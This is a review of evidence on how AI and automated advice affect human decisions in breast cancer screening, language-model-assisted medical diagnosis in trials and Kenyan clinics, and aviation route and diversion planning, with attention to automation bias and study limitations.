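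Part of the effect in MASAI may come from how radiologists divided their attention. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-scoring examinations and more reluctant to recall women with low scores. The same tendency to be influenced by AI leads them to make mistakes when a suggestion is wrong. It is useful if the scores are accurate enough that it helps radiologists find more cancers than it causes them to miss.

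Radiologists still rejected most of the AI's strongest warnings. They were supposed to recall every woman in its highest risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women, or about 255. Recalling the other 400 would have increased recalls in the AI group by more than a third.

The results may not carry over to every clinic. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and all but two of the radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening images. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, as in Korea, AI cannot reduce the workload by removing a second reading.

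### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use the AI

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on PRAIM, a larger German study in more varied conditions. It covered 12 screening sites, 119 radiologists and five makes of mammography machine. They analysed 461,818 of the 463,094 women screened. Two radiologists read every examination, and the AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of them used the AI.

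The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, labelled more than half of the examinations "normal". It also raised an alert if a radiologist called an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. It gave no advice on the cases in between.

Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists could also see the "normal" labels in the viewer's worklist before choosing. Some read all the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer lacked a useful zoom function.

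This habit could make any AI look bad. Suppose the AI labels 600 of a radiologist's 1,000 examinations normal, and all 8 cancers are among the other 400. If she reads the 600 with the AI and the 400 without it, the AI group has no cancers and the control group has 20 per 1,000, even if the AI has no effect on her reading.

Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan when they learned of the problem. For each examination, they estimated the probability that radiologists would use the AI, based on which radiologists were reading it and whether the AI had labelled it normal. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with the AI as without it.

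| | AI, raw | No AI, raw | AI, adjusted | No AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | **6.7** | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | **17.9%** | 14.9% |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection, from about 8% to 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and turns a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. The raw rise probably reflects differences between radiologists, since those who used the AI most may also have recalled the most women. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, but the AI's estimated benefit depends heavily on whether this one was right.

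Several checks support this finding. Adjusting for the women's age, breast density and screening round as well left the gain unchanged. The team also ran the analysis on a "placebo" that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check could have missed a sizeable bias. The adjustment also doesn't account for what radiologists saw in the images. If some radiologists noticed a suspicious spot and then changed software before filing their report, the groups would still differ.

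PRAIM gives weaker evidence than MASAI that the extra cancers detected with AI are clinically important. About 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were in situ. Detection of invasive cancers was 7.8% higher with AI, but the confidence interval includes zero. Detection of the fastest-growing invasive cancers (grade 3) was 29% lower, though this may be due to chance because the team examined many subgroups. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, will be a better test, but the 2025 results don't include them.

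MASAI's 44% saving was in the number of readings, not in radiologists' time, which probably fell by somewhat less. The second readings that MASAI saved were all of examinations with lower AI scores, which are probably quicker to read. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the AI had labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others.

### When does an alert change the result?

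Vara's alerts had a clearer effect than those in the Copenhagen trial, where correct warnings of cardiac arrest hardly helped emergency dispatchers. The AI rated 3,959 examinations in PRAIM's AI group as suspicious enough for an alert.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI found the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called them normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the reading | 1,077 |
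| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | **204** |

About 9% of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 18% of alerts that were correct in Copenhagen. The radiologists' alerts were no more reliable, but they added more to what the clinician already knew. Vara's software showed an alert only if the radiologist had not already found the examination suspicious, whereas the Copenhagen dispatchers would have recognised most of the cardiac arrests anyway.

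The rarity and timing of the alerts probably helped too. Radiologists saw an alert in fewer than 1 in 100 examinations. It appeared after they had formed their own opinion and while they still had time to look again, whereas a dispatcher has to decide while the caller is still talking. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on the examinations that triggered an alert, compared with 16 seconds on those labelled normal.

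The benefit also depends on how clinicians respond to the alerts. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and a consensus conference recalled about half of the women whose alerts they accepted. Of those recalled, 38% had cancer, a far higher share than among recalls in general. Accepting the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected might have found more cancers, but it would also have sent many more cases to the conference. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use later diagnoses to find out how often the rejections were right.

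Their claim that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed may be too strong. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI. The other radiologist may have flagged some of the same cancers, and one positive reading was enough to send the case to a conference.

The "normal" label may have made radiologists less careful, causing them to miss some cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with that label, while those in the control group found 25 among 107,164, almost twice the rate. But the numbers of cancers are small, and radiologists who noticed something suspicious may have moved those examinations out of the AI group by switching software.

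### Leaving low-risk examinations unread

If so few cancers are in examinations labelled "normal", a clinic could save much more work by not reading those examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that doing this in PRAIM would have left radiologists with 57% fewer examinations to read. The gain in detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% below the control group's.

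Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of gate-keeping on 31,301 women in Spain. Two radiologists read every examination without AI. In a parallel procedure, the AI cleared low-risk examinations by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. Because of the readings without AI, radiologists could still find a cancer that the AI had wrongly cleared.

The AI procedure reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, according to the summary published by France's Institut national du cancer. But it also raised recalls by 14.8% (interval 9.0% to 20.6%), so it failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. The German calculation predicted the opposite. The Spanish radiologists used AI support when reading the remaining examinations, which may have led them to recall women they would otherwise have cleared.

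In ordinary mammography, the AI procedure found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled about 13 more women per 1,000. That is about 8 extra recalls per extra cancer, compared with about one in MASAI. With tomosynthesis, a scan that shows the breast in thin layers, detection and recalls changed little, but the workload fell by about as much as it did with ordinary mammography. Allegretto notes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalls that found cancer held steady overall. Many clinics might accept this trade-off, but a clinic with too few staff to investigate the women it recalls would only have moved the work from reading rooms to follow-up appointments.

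### Why do results differ between programmes?

| Study | Use of AI | Cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | Change in recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One or two readers, depending on score | 6.4 and 5.0 | +8%, not significant |
| PRAIM, Germany | Labels and alerts, two readers | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) | −2.5%, not significant |
| Spanish trial | AI clears low-risk cases | 7.3 and 6.3 | **+14.8%** |
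| AI-STREAM, Korea | Support for one reader | 5.7 and 5.0 | No significant change |
| Stockholm | AI replaces one of two readers | 4.7 and 4.5 | **−4%** |
| Denmark | AI-assisted double reading | 8.2 and 7.0 | **−20.5%** |

The Danish figures come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, which also reports a 33.5% fall in reading workload. These figures are not from a randomised trial, so other changes in the programme could explain part of the improvement.

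Detection was higher with AI in all six studies, while recalls fell in some and rose in others. However, when Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million examinations, both detection and recalls were practically the same with AI as with double reading (the ratio for detection was 1.01, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.07). But some of those studies ran the AI on old images. If only the AI flags a cancer in an old image, nobody recalled the woman at the time, so the cancer may never be counted. Such studies are good for checking whether AI misses many cancers that radiologists find, but they can underestimate how many extra cancers it finds.

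Averages across programmes are of limited use because the results depend on where each clinic sets its thresholds. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, AI-STREAM and the Stockholm study but advises against using the pooled result, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

A threshold that works in one place may also not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that had done well on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate the threshold because the new data differed from the old. Something similar may have happened in MASAI, where the developers had set the software to give about a tenth of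 examinations a score of 10, but only 7.2% received one. As a result, fewer women had two readers than the design implied. The trial's results were still good, but in a programme that leaves low-scoring examinations unread, the same shortfall in high scores would leave more women without any reader.

England launched a larger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun. With more than six times as many women as MASAI, the trial could give a much more precise estimate of the effect on interval cancers if the researchers follow the women for long enough.

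## Do doctors diagnose better with a language model?

On written and simulated cases, doctors have usually diagnosed better with a language model than without one, although the best-known early trial found no clear gain. None of the trials below established that doctors with a model do better than the model alone. In Kenyan clinics, clinicians with a language model made fewer errors, but their patients did not clearly recover better.

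A language model can read a whole case written in ordinary language, including the patient's symptoms, examination and test results, and suggest almost any diagnosis, whereas screening software looks for one disease in one kind of image.

### The 2024 trial of GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors in the United States an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. The trial took place in late 2023, with an early model and doctors who were mostly new to such tools.

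For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know which group a doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 may have raised scores modestly or lowered them slightly.

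The researchers also gave GPT-4 the same cases by itself, three times each, with a prompt they had refined. Its median score was 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it (interval 2 to 30). A doctor who had pasted each case into GPT-4 with that prompt and copied its answer would probably have scored well above her colleagues.

The scoring may have exaggerated this lead. Of the 19 points for each case, 15 were for the three possible diagnoses and the evidence about them, and a blank box scored zero. GPT-4 can fill in every box within seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave out findings that seem obvious to her. Only 4 points were for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. The odds of a better final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high for doctors with GPT-4, but the confidence interval (0.7 to 2.8)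 is compatible with no difference.

### Why did GPT-4 help so little?

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors wrote poor prompts, since they had no training in how to question the model. They also suggest that a different kind of interaction might work better, such as a model that points out findings that don't fit the diagnoses under consideration. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists two more possible causes. Doctors may have anchored on their first diagnosis, meaning that they stuck too closely to it, or they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. (The review attributes both ideas to Goh and colleagues, whose paper proposes neither.)

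The trial tested none of these explanations, but its closest evidence is a comparison of doctors by how often they used language models. Those who used them more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, and the others scored half a point lower, but both confidence intervals include zero.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same six cases and scoring to test a more structured way of using the AI. They gave 70 doctors a customised version of GPT-4 and showed them how to paste in the whole case, so nobody needed to write a good prompt. They randomly assigned each session of up to five doctors to an AI-first or AI-second arm. The 27 doctors in the AI-first arm could see the AI's assessment before writing their own. The 43 in the AI-second arm wrote their answers, pasted them in with the case, and then kept or revised them.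 The AI also compared its assessment with the doctor's and criticised both.

| | Average score | Gain over unaided answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors unaided | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | **6.8 points** (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | **9.9 points** (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Both arms showed augmentation, but neither showed synergy. The AI alone had the highest average score, although its lead was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, which seems to be the median. The AI's scores may understate its performance, because the graders counted only the first three of its seven proposed next steps, and nobody had told it to list the best ones first.

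The pooled studies did not include a randomised comparison between doctors who see the AI's answer before giving their own and doctors who see it afterwards. One such comparison found no clear overall difference. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 3.0 points higher, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16), but this was one of several secondary comparisons and needs repeating.

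Even if seeing the AI's answers first is better, anchoring by doctors may not be the reason, because the AI also anchored on the doctors, despite instructions to analyse each case independently before considering their answers. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, but all three of a comparable doctor's diagnoses only 3% of the time when it hadn't. A second opinion that partly repeats the first is less likely to catch its errors. Software could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answers until the model has finished its analysis.

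The "unaided" score is also an imperfect baseline, because it comes from the first answers in the AI-second arm, where doctors knew they could revise their answers and may have tried less hard. That probably made little difference, since they scored about the same as the unaided doctors in the 2024 trial. But a second look at the case might have improved their answers even without the AI, and this trial had no arm in which doctors revised their answers without it.

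The 4 points for the final diagnosis and next steps account for nearly half of the total improvement in the AI-second arm, so the gain did not come only from filling in more boxes. Scores on those points rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In those 12 cases, the doctors had a better answer before they consulted the AI.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the better results. The design may have helped, but their doctors also had more practice with AI. In their trial, 39% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the 2024 trial. Giving the model the whole case could also account for much of the gain by itself. To separate these causes, a trial would have to compare the customised model with ordinary GPT-4, with both given the same full text.

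The type of decision may matter as well. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also took about two minutes longer per case, and the extra time spent thinking may partly explain the improvement.

### A live assistant in simulated consultations

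Doctors don't need to write prompts for an assistant that listens to the consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one with 13 family doctors in Madrid. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o from a script. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor could see the assistant's suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations as the conversation went on. The assistant used GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, and more than 1,000 clinical guidelines.

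The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 65% of consultations without the assistant and 75% with it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 to 22.6. For the first diagnosis on the list, the adjusted gain was 9.2 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 20.1, which just includes zero. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant.

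The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from looking anything up. The unaided doctors in the 2024 trial could use their normal references. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, but three doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing which consultations had used it, and the data are public.

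The AI also ran unseen during the unaided consultations, so the researchers could compare it with the doctors in both groups, and they found no significant difference in either. In the aided group, the doctors' odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.24 times the AI's, with an interval from 0.45 to 3.44, so the doctors could have been considerably better or worse than the AI. Describing the AI as working "alone" also overstates its independence, because it relied on a doctor to question the patient.

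In the published counts, the AI's main suggestion, meaning what it rated as highly likely, was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis was correct when the AI's main suggestion was right and when it was wrong. Its figures are based on the assumption that the judges counted the two as matching whenever both were correct.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
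|---|---|---|
| Doctors who did not see the AI | 47 of 73 (64%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| Doctors who saw the AI | 73 of 89 (82%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

Doctors diagnosed better with the AI than without it when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. In the aided consultations, the AI's main suggestion was right 89 times. The doctors corrected 6 of its errors but failed to follow it in 16 cases where it was right, which left them with 79 correct first diagnoses, 10 fewer than the AI. However, the AI could rate more than one diagnosis as highly likely, which would inflate its count.

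Cusacovich and colleagues measured overreliance differently, by counting how often a doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion from the AI. This happened in 57% of such cases when doctors could see the suggestion and 40% when they couldn't, an adjusted difference of 17 points (interval −2.7 to 36.8). Because doctors in the 40% made the same mistake as the AI independently, not all of the 57% can be attributed to automation bias.

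The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do harm in the easiest, where it fell by 8. But the researchers judged a case's difficulty by how well unaided doctors in the same study diagnosed it, and each case had an average of only three unaided consultations. As with the radiologists Yu and colleagues studied, chance could therefore explain much of this pattern, and also the finding that the weakest doctors gained most.

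### What happens when the advice is deliberately wrong?

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong advice directly by planting errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan this way. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

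Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given recommendations with the planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the doctors' leading diagnosis was correct about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong, compared with 90.5% when it was unaltered. On that assumption, wrong advice made them roughly four times as likely to make a mistake.

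A model's own errors could do more harm than planted ones because they tend to occur where the case itself is confusing, which could make them harder to notice. They could also do less harm, since few clinics would use a model that was wrong half the time. The trial had no unaided arm, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Training evidently did not make these doctors immune to bad advice, though it may have reduced the harm. The evidence that training improves results with good advice is also hard to interpret. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 doctors. Because all of them had AI training, the trial can measure the effect of a model on trained doctors' diagnoses but not the effect of the training.

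Another approach is to change how doctors receive the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, tested prompting them to match their scrutiny to the reliability of the advice. The trial's protocol, from December 2025, refers to ChatGPT-5.1, which is much newer than the models in the trials above. Newer models should help doctors more but will probably also be harder for doctors to beat, as the stronger AIs were in the pooled studies.

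### Do written cases overstate the AI?

The doctors and the AI in the trials by Goh and Everett worked from written cases, for which someone else had already questioned the patient, examined her and decided which facts to record. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against treating the 92% score as a reason to let a model diagnose patients without a doctor.

Selecting the facts for a written case makes diagnosis easier for both the doctor and the AI, but it probably favours the AI. In a consulting room, a doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe or notice that she hesitates before answering. A written case either omits this information or gives it to the AI too. Doctors have the best chance of correcting the AI when they have information it lacks, like the broken leg that the formula in Meehl's example didn't include, and written cases remove much of that chance.

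Results from radiology suggest that a model can depend heavily on an expert's description. In a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when it read radiologists' descriptions of chest images. GPT-4o, which received the images, was right in 27%. The descriptions listed the relevant findings, but they can't explain the whole difference because GPT-5 is also the stronger model.

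Conversation by itself may be less of a problem for a model than a patient's biased account. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) tested six models on 1,273 exam cases. Each model's accuracy changed by no more than 6 points when it got the case through dialogue instead of reading it all at once. Accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient's account reflected a cognitive bias. Orderly written cases leave out such accounts, which doctors hear every day and may also be misled by.

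Written cases probably overstate how well an AI would diagnose alone, but they don't necessarily overstate how much it would help a doctor. A tired doctor in a busy clinic with few colleagues to ask may make more mistakes than a doctor who volunteers for a trial, which would give the AI more to catch.

### Live clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, treat most patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the use of a GPT-4o tool called AI Consult in these clinics. The tool checks the record whenever a clinician finishes a section. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

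Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025, though the two groups in the analysis add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | **32%** (22% to 41%) | 11 |
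| Choice of tests | **10%** (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | **16%** (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | **13%** (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. For treatment errors, the shares were about 57% and 49%. The tool could thus help clinicians prevent many errors, but most remained. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

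In the first month, clinicians ignored many of the alerts. Those with the tool left red alerts unresolved in almost as many visits as their colleagues, who couldn't see them. Penda then coached the clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them and told them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The ignored alerts are much more direct evidence that clinicians disregard correct advice than anything in the 2024 trial, since Penda had reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound.

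The coaching also makes the result harder to interpret. In the first month, before coaching began, the reduction in diagnostic errors was 6%, with an interval that includes zero. Korom and colleagues attribute the later improvement largely to the coaching, but by then the clinicians had also had more time to learn, and Penda had fixed delays in the software. Only clinicians with the tool received the coaching and feedback, so the study measures the combined effect of all three. Other clinics may not see the same reduction if they only install the software.

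The reviewers judged only the written records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and reviewers may rate a fuller note higher even if the patient received the same care. Reviewers also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but that disagreement should affect both groups alike.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the reviewers. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. Assignment was random and the reviewers didn't know which group each case came from, which limits how far these interests could affect the main comparison, but an independent trial would still be more convincing.

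The tool had no clear benefit for patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients (p = 0.23). Only about 39% answered the follow-up call. Their answers may also be a poor measure of the quality of care, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who hadn't.

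Penda found no case in which the tool's advice directly caused harm, and its records suggest that alerts could sometimes have prevented harm. In each group, one patient died after the tool had raised red alerts. One patient's clinician had no access to the alerts. The other patient died early in the study, when alerts did not always appear, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

A second trial at Penda mainly measured patients' outcomes. ReachMD reports that researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, which was not a significant difference. According to epocrates, the trial included 9,691 patients, and blinded reviewers again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool. The University of Birmingham's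 *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* also reports better decisions without a significant change in short-term outcomes.

Both results can be true. Treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients even without the tool, so most of the errors it prevented probably would not have changed how patients felt two weeks later. The trial was also too small to show whether the tool changes the rate of treatment failure. By a rough calculation, its results are compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer failures with the tool to more than a third more, and allowing for differences between clinicians would widen that range.

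Two weeks is also too short to show some benefits that clinicians hope for. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. If Njeri had missed it, the child might have seemed no worse 14 days later, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success.

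## What has aviation learned about pilots, controllers and automated advice?

Computer advice has helped pilots find efficient routes and make some decisions faster. But in simulators, it has led some pilots to accept a poor route or airport that most pilots without the advice avoided. Some emergencies leave no time to weigh advice, so aviation has had to settle in advance whether the machine or the human decides.

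The systems described below follow rules that engineers wrote or, in one series of experiments, a script. None of them learns from data, so these studies mainly show how people respond to advice.

### A poor route around a storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested three versions of flight-planning software on 30 airline pilots, ten per version. Each pilot had to find a way around bad weather in four simulated flights. In the simplest version, pilots sketched their own routes on a map and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another version also let them ask for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The most automated version had both tools and displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem.

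On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the automatic suggestion was a poor route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. The software suggested it because it treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose this route, compared with three of those who could ask for a suggestion and four of those who got one automatically. The researchers reported no significance test. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap as large as one against four in about 30% of such experiments.

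The first flight gives stronger evidence that suggestions change how pilots plan. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it proposed, which passed fairly close to a storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther away. The sketchers had to pick each leg to draw a route, so they zoomed in on the point where the short route turned towards the storm and asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the whole route on a national map and decided it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable on that flight, so the sketchers' caution gained them nothing. But the same habit could have protected them on the way to San Antonio.

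Nine of the ten pilots given automatic suggestions explored routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups, so those who accepted the poor route had not simply done as the computer suggested. Several of them worked out the better western route but rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes. They then accepted the computer's route without examining its risks as strictly. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Asking an expert to consider an alternative may therefore not be enough if the computer's suggestion remains the default.

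Leaving the pilots to plan alone also had drawbacks. On the second flight, four of the ten sketchers turned south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind display. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north. On the way to San Antonio, one sketcher flew around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route would have.

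Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They did not test this, and they warn that pilots might overlook a good route that the computer did not show.

### When the aid is silent or wrong

An automated aid can mislead people in two ways. They may miss a problem because the aid doesn't report it, which psychologists call an omission error, or they may follow a wrong instruction, which is a commission error. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both.

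Eighty students each did a simplified flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid was right for 88 of 100 events, silent for 6 and wrong for 6. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always correct.

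| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | **83.0** | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | **5.8** |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | **6.0** |
| All | 100 | **88.7** | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains after subtracting the two rows above it from the unaided total. When the aid was silent, any response counted as noticing the event.)

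With the aid, students handled about 11 more events correctly when it was right and about 6 fewer when it failed. The net gain of 5 is augmentation, but there was hardly any synergy, because students using the aid handled less than one event more correctly than the aid would have alone. The aid's instructions were right for 88 of the 100 events. Students correctly handled 5.6 of the 12 events where it failed, but got 5.0 of the other 88 wrong despite a correct instruction.

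Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the missed events as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. Whether that alarm is justified depends on which events are dangerous. If a mistake when the aid fails is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a mistake on the other events, these students would have been safer without the aid, even though they scored higher with it. An aid that failed less often would be worth having at a higher ratio, as long as people didn't become worse at catching its failures.

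The students often failed to check the aid even though they doubted it. On average, they thought it reported about 81% of events, when it reported 94%. They still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and 9 of the 39 students followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

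Airliners have two pilots, so one might notice what the other misses. Skitka tested this with another 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the 6 events that the aid didn't report and followed 3.25 of its 6 wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference. In each pair, the "co-pilot" also had multiplication problems to do, which may have left little attention for the screen. Still, the result is a reason not to count a second person as an independent check when both people rely on the same aid.

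The researchers also tried some simple remedies. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no significant effect, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the teaching didn't reduce the number of events they missed when the aid was silent. This makes sense, because an instruction is a cue to check, and they have no such cue when the aid is silent.

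Students playing a computer game may behave differently from professionals, so we can't infer from these error rates how often pilots make such mistakes, but pilots do make them. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or pilots who were already careful may have been more likely to feel accountable.

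Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared. A pilot who honestly reports having checked the instruments may therefore be wrong. To find out how often experts verify an aid's output, an airline or hospital would do better to record what the experts look at than to ask them.

### Choosing where to land

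When a flight can't reach its destination, the crew has to divert to another airport, and a bad choice can be disastrous. Zhang, Storath and colleagues, in *Resilience Through Appropriation*, give the example of Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover. Its landing gear did not fully retract after take-off, so it burned more fuel than planned. The captain tried to reach Vienna instead of landing at nearby Zagreb, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The fuel ran out, and the aircraft crash-landed short of the runway.

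The pilots interviewed for that paper said they would not blindly trust a computer's advice on diversions, but they also didn't want to work out during an emergency how far to trust it. A later experiment, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), shows why this is a problem. It tested four versions of a tablet tool on 32 professional pilots from German airlines, each flying alone in an Airbus A320 simulator. Every version had a table of the surrounding airports showing runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel.

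The information-only version did nothing more. The recommendation version ranked the airports after an emergency began and recommended up to three. The continuous-support version was available throughout the flight and marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red, but it never recommended an airport. The combined version gave continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The researchers had tuned the ranking formula by hand, and it used so many criteria that pilots could not easily see why an airport came first.

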